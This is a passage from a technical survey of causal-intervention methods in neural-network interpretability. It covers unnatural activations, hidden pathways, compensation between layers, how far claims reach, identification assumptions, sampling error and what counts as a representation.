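Every natural activation of the three-unit network has the form $(x, 0, x)$, so $(1,-1,0)$ is unnatural. The legitimate swap of $h_1$ also gives an unnatural activation, $(-1,0,1)$, but this is harmless because the output doesn't depend on $h_3$. An unnatural activation is therefore a reason to look further, but it doesn't prove there is an error.

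Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show that interventions can hardly avoid producing unnatural activations. Suppose a network's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is 1.41 from the origin. They prove that the only convex shape such swaps never leave is a box aligned with the swapped coordinates.

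To measure the departure, they compare the changed activations $\hat h_j$ with natural activations $h_i$ that have the values the intervention was meant to produce. Their main measure is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that one set of points must travel to match the other:

$$\text{EMD} = \min_{\gamma}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}\gamma_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - \hat h_j\rVert$$

where $\gamma_{ij}$ is the extent to which point $i$ is matched with point $j$. The distance between sets of natural activations serves as a baseline. Difference-of-means interventions, sparse-autoencoder reconstructions and Boundless DAS all exceeded it. Grant and colleagues stress that this doesn't make the findings from these methods wrong.

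They describe two harmless kinds of departure from natural activations. In one, the change lies in directions that don't affect any later computation. In the other, the combination of values is new but doesn't cross any boundary where later layers would respond differently. For example, a model might encode a singular subject as −1 in short sentences and −3 in long ones, while later layers respond only to the sign. Swapping −1 into a long sentence creates a new combination, but the model still treats the subject as singular.

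### Hidden pathways and delayed effects

A departure from natural activations is harmful if it activates what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. They construct an example with three hidden units, each outputting 0 unless its input is positive. The network classifies an input as A if the units' outputs sum to more than 0. Each class has two natural activations, and the intervention adds the difference between the class averages to the activations for B.

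| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first case | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second case | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, either case | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first case, after the intervention | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second case, after the intervention | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The intervention turns both cases of B into A, but in the first case it does so only through unit 3, which no natural activation switches on.

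As a check, Grant and colleagues move the changed activation to the nearest point between the two natural activations for A. Unit 3 then switches off and the answer is no longer A. This check is strict because it also undoes the effect in the second case, which used a unit that is active for A. The nearest point is midway between the two natural activations, and the network doesn't classify that point as A either.

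A hidden pathway can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues add a class C, whose score depends on unit 3 and on a number supplied by the context. When that number is 0.5, the changed activation for the first case of B still leads to A. When it is 1, the network outputs C, although none of the four natural activations would do so in that context. An experiment using only the first context would not detect this effect. Researchers can't test every context, so Grant and colleagues recommend testing several and reporting how far the changed activations depart from natural ones.

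### Training swaps to stay closer to natural activations

Grant and colleagues also try to reduce the departure during the search. For each swap, they average natural activations that have the intended values of the variables. They then add a penalty to the DAS loss for the distance between this average, $h^*$, and the swapped activation $h'$:

$$L = L_{\text{DAS}} + \epsilon\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert h'-h^*\rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(h',h^*)\right)$$

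On the price task from the Alpaca experiment, small values of $\epsilon$ brought the swapped activations closer to natural ones without lowering IIA.

On artificial data with ten classes, they tested replacing the DAS loss with a modified penalty that applied only to the subspaces for the variables. The earth mover's distance fell from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA stayed above 99%. The directions also transferred better to classes that the search hadn't used.

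The penalty reduces harmful and harmless departures alike, and Grant and colleagues have no reliable way to tell them apart. It also requires natural examples of every intended combination of values, which they had to generate specially for the price task. A smaller average distance makes swaps less likely to activate hidden pathways but doesn't guarantee that every swap avoids them.

### Testing whether a route carries the effect

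Another approach is to find which route carries the effect of a swap. *Hidden APIs in Language Models* (Ma, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studies whether several later operations read the same internal state. In one task, the model reads a description of a program's memory, and the researchers save its internal state before revealing whether the next request is to run, check, copy or update something. They look for a compact code in that state that serves all these operations, and trace paths from where the model forms the code to where later components read it.

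They then block a path and measure how much of an intervention's effect disappears:

$$\text{mediated fraction} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{total}} - \Delta_{\text{blocked}}}{\Delta_{\text{total}}}$$

In experiments on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3-8B, the paths aligned with the code carried 0.749 of the effect, compared with 0.150 for matched null paths. In a related test of necessity and restoration, the aligned paths scored 0.683 and the null paths 0.121. The null paths covered similar distances, had the same number of dimensions and similar activation sizes, and received interventions of similar strength. They were also matched for how strongly they respond to interventions in general. This last match is the most relevant because a path that merely responds to intervention should do no better than its matched null path.

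The mediated fraction alone doesn't show that a model uses a route naturally. In the three-unit network, holding $h_2$ at 0 after the swap along $(0,1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ returns the output to 1, so by this formula $h_2$ mediates the entire effect. Yet the network never uses $h_2$ in ordinary runs, where holding it at 0 changes nothing. Researchers therefore also have to block the route on unedited inputs and find that performance suffers.

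Ma and colleagues also tested their full procedure on 16 small networks with known designs. It identified 14 correctly, but it wrongly indicated a shared code in one of the 12 networks without one. That is a false positive rate of 8.3%, above the 5% they had set as tolerable.

Simpler checks for a direction inside one component are to swap the whole component, to remove the disconnected part of the direction, and to compare the swapped values with the range on ordinary inputs. In GPT-2's feedforward block, the two orders of the names differed much more clearly along the disconnected part than along the part that affects the output. Makelov and colleagues also recommend searching in the residual stream, because no earlier component can bypass a swap there.

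### When later layers compensate

The opposite error can arise when an intervention changes little. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. It measured each attention layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the layer's output is replaced with its output on other prompts and later layers can respond to the change.

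The total effect should be at least as large as the direct effect, because damage to one layer can spread to those after it. In most layers it was smaller, because later layers had changed their behaviour. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. Late feedforward blocks, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less. At middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the loss. If a layer normally contributes 2.0 to the logit, removing it therefore costs only about

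$$-2.0 + 1.4 = -0.6$$

and a researcher who measured only the final change would greatly underestimate the layer's normal role.

Earlier work had found backup attention heads in GPT-2 Small and suspected that they were caused by dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation because their model was trained without dropout. They don't know what causes the effect.

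*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) finds that layers correct each other even without an intervention. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added to the residual stream, mostly in the first two thirds of the network. The cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions was typically between −0.3 and −0.15, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. The pattern is absent at the start of training and develops during it.

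Patrawala and colleagues tested whether a layer responds to the previous layer's contribution by scaling that contribution before the next layer received it. Doubling the contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer's output pointed partly in the direction of the missing contribution, especially in early layers. They caution that such extreme changes are themselves unnatural, and that the compensation may come from a separate mechanism.

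They also estimated which changes survive the next layer. If that layer responds to a small change $\Delta$ by adding $\lambda\Delta$, the change that remains is

$$\Delta + \lambda\Delta = (1+\lambda)\,\Delta$$

Along the strongest directions of a layer's contribution, $\lambda$ was most often near −1 or near 0.5. The next layer therefore cancels changes along some of these directions almost entirely and amplifies changes along others by about half. A swap along a cancelled direction could fail even if the direction carries the right variable. This is a prediction, since Patrawala and colleagues didn't swap task variables.

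A stronger intervention may overcome the correction, and they suggest this is why steering sometimes requires setting features to up to ten times their normal maximum. But stronger interventions also move the activations further from their natural range, so avoiding a false negative this way increases the risk of a false positive.

These results also weaken one of Makelov and colleagues' arguments by showing that partly cancelling contributions are common in many models. They don't settle the dispute, because the cancellation is between layers, not inside one feedforward block, and GPT-2 is one of the two families in which Patrawala and colleagues didn't find it.

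### Checking a null result

Researchers can detect compensation by recording what later components contribute before and after an intervention, as McGrath and colleagues did. They can also prevent it by freezing later components at their original values. But a variable may affect the output only through later components. The position of a name in GPT-2, for example, matters because later attention heads use it to fetch the name. Freezing those heads would make the position look irrelevant, so researchers should freeze only the components they suspect of compensating.

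Changing several components together is often more informative than changing one alone. McGrath and colleagues describe two simple networks in which a component $x$ carries the input $u$ and a later component $f$ responds to it, with the output $y = x + f$. The table shows the output when a researcher sets components to 0.

| Later component | Nothing removed | $x$ removed | $x$ and $f$ removed |
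|---|---|---|---|
| A backup that supplies $u$ only if $x$ is missing | $u$ | $u$ | 0 |
| An eraser that always cancels $x$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing $x$ alone has no effect in either network, but the first normally relies on $x$ and the second does not. Researchers can tell the networks apart only by removing both components. Similarly, removing the candidate subspace for the carry in Llama-3.1-8B barely affected addition, but to conclude that the model doesn't use that subspace, researchers would also have to show that no later component had replaced what they removed.

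## Deciding what a result supports

A researcher can easily claim more than the experiment showed, even after an intervention passes these checks. "Layer 8 holds the position of the name" could mean that swapping the activation there changes the answer, that GPT-2 can't answer without that activation, or that the activation represents the position and could represent it incorrectly. Each reading needs different evidence. The table lists the main claims, from weakest to strongest.

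| Claim | Evidence it needs | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The site affects the answer | Changing the activation there alters the answer more than random changes of the same size do | Which information matters |
| The site carries this variable and not a correlate | Swaps give the answers this variable predicts, on pairs where each rival predicts another answer | Whether the model can do without it |
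| The model needs the variable | Removing it causes the expected errors on ordinary inputs, and a lack of effect counts only after a check for backups | Whether this holds for other inputs |
| The same variable serves a stated range of inputs | A subspace fixed beforehand works on new inputs from every part of that range | Inputs outside the range |
| The model represents the variable | Some wrong answers come from a wrong value, and correcting the value corrects the answer | Which theory of representation is right |

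Evidence for a stronger claim doesn't always establish the weaker ones. Erasing grammatical number from BERT showed that the model needs something at the subject noun, but didn't show whether this is the number of the subject or of the most recent noun. Conversely, if a model stores a variable in two places, both carry the variable, but the model may not need either one on its own.

### Average effects and single cases

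*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims with a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The scheme distinguishes three questions: whether two things go together, whether changing one changes the other, and whether a change would have led to a different outcome in one particular case. Evidence that answers one of these questions isn't enough to answer the next.

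One example is a model that refuses harmful requests. A probe that predicts refusal shows only that refusal is decodable. If an intervention on one layer makes refusals more frequent, it shows that changing that layer changes refusal under the tested conditions. It doesn't show that the layer is *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the effect will hold for new ways of tricking the model. After someone has tricked the model, an investigator may also ask which change would have made it refuse that prompt.

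A typical intervention experiment compares averages over a set of prompts:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[p(y \mid \text{do}(h := \tilde h), x)\right] \neq \mathbb{E}_x\left[p(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here "do" means that the researcher sets the activation $h$ to the value $\tilde h$. A claim about a single prompt $x_0$ has a different form:

$$y_{h \leftarrow \tilde h}(x_0) \neq y(x_0)$$

The average effect can hide large effects on individual prompts. If an intervention raises the probability of "is" by 0.6 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 0.6 on the other half, the average effect is zero.

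A researcher can test a single case in a network by running the same prompt twice, with and without the change, whereas a patient can't both take a drug and not take it. Joshi and colleagues' scheme allows for claims about one run that are true without generalising to other inputs. A claim about a single case needs further assumptions if nobody has run the intervention on that prompt, or if the claim is about a variable instead of an activation.

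Testing the claim "if the model had treated the subject as singular, it would have written 'is'" requires an edit that changes only the subject's number. The researcher must also decide whether to freeze later layers or let them respond to the edit, because the results can differ if those layers compensate for it. Joshi and colleagues list as an open question when researchers can use activation patching in transformers to answer such questions about a single case.

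Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the evidence for them. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed, for example because a paper used "encodes" to describe a result from activation patching. The count depends on how strongly one reads such verbs, and Joshi and colleagues attribute the gap to unsettled terminology, not to unreliable findings.

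Some researchers, including Neel Nanda, prefer a practical standard, in which a method is judged by whether it succeeds on well-chosen test tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that such success is weak evidence about other tasks unless the test rules out explanations that would work on the test tasks but fail elsewhere. They cite model edits that stop working when someone rephrases the prompt. The practical standard may be enough for exploration, but a claim that a model computes a task variable is about why it succeeds, so the evidence has to rule out those explanations.

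### Stating the assumptions

Statisticians call a causal claim identified if unlimited data of the available kind would settle it. If a claim isn't identified, more of the same data won't help. For example, a million swaps of $a+b$ can't show whether the network added the numbers or looked up the sum. Identification therefore depends on assumptions about the experiment, and economists routinely state these assumptions in their own work.

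Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked whether ten interpretability papers stated their identification assumptions. None had a section on them, although six discussed some. Five papers treated a good validation score as support for a causal claim without stating what else had to be true, and three partly did so. The other two distinguished a good score from support for a causal claim. Both were about how such scores fail, and one was Makelov and colleagues' paper on unused routes.

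According to Lin and Liu, DAS assumes that the match between network and causal model holds under intervention, and that the search finds a real alignment rather than an artefact. A high IIA doesn't establish the second assumption, as the results from untrained networks showed.

The audit covered only ten papers, which Lin and Liu chose deliberately and one person rated. They then extended it to 30 papers and again found no such section, but the raters saw only abstracts and basic details, so they couldn't check the main text for one. The number of papers that substituted a score for an assumption was 19 or 26, depending on how they resolved disagreements between the raters. A paper can also address the problem without such a section. The Alpaca study has none, but it reports a control with random rotations and acknowledges that it may miss non-linear variables.

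Lin and Liu want papers to say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, test them or say what would count against them, and explain how the conclusion changes if they fail. The last of these is probably the most useful to a reader. For a swap experiment, it might look like this:

| Assumption | What is left if it fails |
|---|---|
| Rival variables predict different answers on the chosen pairs | The site affects the answer, through an unknown variable |
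| The search didn't create the link, and the swap uses a route that ordinary inputs also use | The researcher can control the answer from this site |
| No later component compensates for a removal | A removal without effect says little about need |
| The test pairs represent the whole range in the claim | The result holds for the kinds of input in the test |

Lin and Liu acknowledge that such lists of assumptions could become a formality. Listing an assumption is informative only if the paper also says which result would have contradicted it.

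### Sampling error

Even a well-identified score comes from a limited number of pairs. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats each score as an estimate of an average over a stated population of inputs and interventions. If $\hat\theta$ is the average score on $n$ independent pairs, $\theta$ is the true average, and each score lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

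$$|\hat\theta - \theta| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For 500 pairs and 95% confidence, the margin of error is 0.061, so an IIA of 0.85 is compatible with a true value from 0.79 to 0.91. A margin of 0.02 requires about 4,600 pairs. The formula assumes that the pairs are independent, and 500 pairs built from the same 30 sentences contain less information than 500 independent pairs.

The formula applies only if the researcher fixed $n$ in advance. Someone who checks the score after every hundred pairs and stops when it looks good has many chances to be lucky. Asiaee's simplest remedy divides the permitted error among all possible stopping points by replacing $\delta$ with

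$$\delta_n = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}$$

These values add up to $\delta$ over all $n$, so the interval stays valid however often the researcher checks the results. But the margin at 500 pairs rises from 0.061 to 0.129.

A second method narrows the interval by imagining a gambler who bets against each candidate value $m$ of the true average. After $n$ scores $B_t$, the gambler's capital is

$$K_n(m) = \prod_{t=1}^{n}\left(1+\lambda_t(B_t-m)\right)$$

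where $\lambda_t$ is a bet based only on earlier scores. If $m$ is the true average, the capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. The researcher therefore rejects any $m$ for which it does. The method gains most when the scores vary little. In GPT-2 Small, Asiaee tested whether restoring 13 attention heads recovers at least 90% of the model's normal preference for the right name in the indirect object task. The betting method confirmed this after 102 trials, and the simpler method needed 1,875.

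Researchers also like to test more cases of the kind where they have seen failures, which distorts a plain average. Suppose sentences with attractors make up 10% of the target population but 50% of the tests, and swaps succeed on 60% of them and on 95% of the others. The plain average is 77.5%. Weighting each test by its share of the population divided by its share of the tests gives

$$0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.60 + 0.5 \times 1.8 \times 0.95 = 0.915$$

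which is the right figure for the target population. Asiaee's procedure always draws some tests from the original population, which keeps the weights from becoming very large.

The choice of interventions can affect a result more than sampling error. Asiaee compressed one layer of a network that recognises handwritten digits from 512 units to 256, then made matching swaps in the original and compressed networks. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the best compressed version agreed with the original in 99% of cases. At 50%, agreement fell to 69%. A report that gives either number without the rule for choosing swaps is incomplete.

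Asiaee tested the methods only on that network and on GPT-2 Small. A narrow interval for IIA is also no evidence that the researcher chose the right variable.

### Why the best of many sites looks too good

Suppose a researcher searches 200 sites, at 10 layers and 20 positions, for a variable with two possible answers. None of the sites carries it, and swaps give the predicted answer half of the time. The researcher measures each site on 100 separate pairs. Any one site has about a 2.8% chance of scoring 60% or more, but the chance that at least one of them does is

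$$1-(1-0.028)^{200} \approx 0.997$$

The best of 200 useless sites scores about 64% on average. The ordinary margin for 100 pairs is 13.6 percentage points, so the interval for this site runs from just over 50% to about 78% and appears to exclude chance, even though the site is useless.

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest one, divides $\delta$ by the number of sites. This widens the margin to 21 points, so the interval includes chance again. Testing the chosen site on 1,000 new pairs is usually better, because the margin falls to about 4 points and a useless site's score should drop to around 50%.

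In a real search, neighbouring sites often share information and researchers test them on the same pairs, so their scores are correlated and the inflation is smaller than in this example. Trying several subspace sizes, training runs and causal models increases the inflation.

### When an internal value can be wrong

A variable can pass all of these tests and still be only a link in a causal chain. Many philosophers would not call that a representation, because they reserve the word for something that can be wrong. Millière and Buckner explain why using a frog's nerve cell that responds to flies and occasionally to bees. If the cell represents whatever activates it, then it represents "fly or bee" and is not wrong when it responds to a bee.

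The same problem arises if an activation takes its plural value after "The key to the cabinets". One could say that it wrongly marks the subject as plural or correctly marks the presence of a plural noun. Millière and Buckner appeal to function to decide between such readings. If training preserved the activation because tracking the subject's number improved the model's predictions, then that tracking is its function, and the plural value is an error.

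One proposed test applies when a model wrongly continues a phrase that has a singular subject with "are". The researcher first checks whether a probe reads "plural" from the activation that normally carries the subject's number. If it does, they change the activation to encode "singular" and leave everything else unchanged. If the model then writes "is", this is evidence that the incorrectly encoded number caused the wrong verb. If the probe instead reads "singular" before any change, the error probably arose elsewhere.

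The correction should use a value typical of singular subjects, because a strong enough push towards the singular might produce "is" whatever caused the error. To show misrepresentation, the original value must also be wrong, not just missing. Supplying Qwen2.5-7B with the author it needed for a two-step question corrected some answers, but the author had rarely been decodable where it was supplied, so this is evidence that values were missing rather than wrong.

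Geiger and colleagues use a weaker standard for misrepresentation. In the task with four objects, they say a variable for "the second pair matches" can misrepresent because a researcher could set it to "false" when the pair does match, making the answer wrong. Any variable that passes a swap test meets this standard. Millière and Buckner's test is stricter because it requires an error that the model makes without intervention.

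Others doubt that representations must be able to misrepresent. *Representation in large language models* gives the example of a map of Toronto that is right about the highways and wrong about everything else. A driver who uses only highways does as well with this map as with a perfect one, while a driver who holds a perfect map upside down reliably gets lost. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't explain success or failure. The paper instead requires that the state carry information the system can exploit, and that its causal role in behaviour stay reliable when conditions change slightly. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also considers a separate condition for misrepresentation redundant for its purposes, because its own conditions already include accuracy and use.

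The map example shows that accuracy isn't the whole explanation, but the highway driver still succeeds because the part of the map they use is accurate. Both sides can learn from the error test, since it can trace a particular failure to a particular value. A researcher who hasn't run the test can still say that the model uses the variable, and that claim doesn't depend on this dispute.

### Causal abstraction as an explanation of computation

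When researchers say that a network "adds two numbers", they claim that it implements a computation. Philosophers have long disagreed about what this requires. Geiger and colleagues propose the principle "no computation without abstraction". Under this principle, a system implements a computation only if its parts can be redescribed, for instance by rotating an activation space, then grouped into variables that respond to interventions as the computation's variables would.

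Geiger and colleagues' main argument is that explaining behaviour through a computation is a kind of causal explanation. A good causal explanation says what would happen if things were different and shows how to control the outcome. Causal abstraction does both in the terms of the task. When it holds, a statement such as "if the first pair had not matched, the answer would have been false" is true of the network as well as of the diagram. Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept causal abstraction as a sufficient condition as well as a necessary one.

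They also give an example that makes this hard to accept. One circuit for the task with four objects checks each pair separately and compares the results. A second circuit checks the first pair, works out the final answer directly from all four objects, and has no separate part for the second pair. But its two values together determine whether the second pair matches:

| Input | First pair matches | Final answer | Do these two values agree? |
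|---|---|---|---|
| (A, A, B, B) | true | true | yes |
| (A, A, B, C) | true | false | no |
| (A, B, C, C) | false | false | yes |
| (A, B, C, D) | false | true | no |

The last column is "yes" exactly when the second pair matches. One can therefore redescribe the second circuit so that it contains this variable, and it then counts as implementing the first circuit's algorithm. But the intervention is strange, because setting "first pair matches" to true in the redescribed circuit also requires rewriting the rule for the final answer so that it depends only on the second pair.

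Many people would say that the second circuit uses a different algorithm. Geiger and colleagues accept that their definition can't exclude this circuit, just as it can't exclude the extremely flexible maps that align any network with any algorithm. They require variables closer to how the system itself works only when an explanation should also predict behaviour on new inputs. This requirement is one reason to prefer linear maps.

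Philosophers such as Jerry Fodor raise a different objection, that computation needs meaning as well as causal structure. Geiger and colleagues answer that an intermediate state can get its meaning from its causal role, but they assume that the inputs and outputs already have meanings. For language models, that assumption is disputed. Their account also describes a network at only one moment. The alignment doesn't show how the network learns, which one would need to know to predict what the network will do after further training.

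Saying that a network implements an algorithm means little unless researchers specify which ways of redescribing the network they allow. For example, other researchers can test the claim that a network implements the algorithm under a rotation of layer 10, for prices below 10 dollars.

### From small models to the strongest ones

Most of the evidence on task variables comes from models with at most 9 billion parameters. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, is the main exception. The developers of the strongest current models keep the weights private, so outside researchers can't run swaps on them. There is no direct evidence here that a variable found in a small open-weight model has the same role in those models.

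The indirect evidence on whether results carry over between models is mixed. Interventions on the intermediate US state redirected answers about capitals in Gemma-2-2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Haiku, three models from different developers. Directions for filler-gap constructions gave similar results in Pythia models from 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. But the Pythia and GPT-2 families seem to use different mechanisms on the indirect object task. Swapping the signal for a claim's authority also had more than twice the effect in one model as in another of about the same size.

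A variable's existence therefore seems more likely to hold across models than its location or the mechanism that uses it. Even its existence is uncertain in a much larger model, which may learn more general procedures but can also memorise more. Adding test items to the training data raised scores more in larger models. Many current models also write out intermediate steps, so they can later read a value from the text instead of from a hidden activation.

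Testing more prompts doesn't help with this question. Five thousand pairs give a precise result for one model, but for a claim about language models in general, the sample size is the number of models. If a finding holds in five out of five randomly chosen models, the 95% lower limit for the share of all such models in which it holds is

$$0.05^{1/5} \approx 0.55$$

Researchers don't choose models at random, and the pool they choose from excludes the strongest models, so even this limit doesn't apply to those models. A developer could partly address this by setting the pairs and predictions in advance and running the same swaps on every size in one model family, up to the largest.
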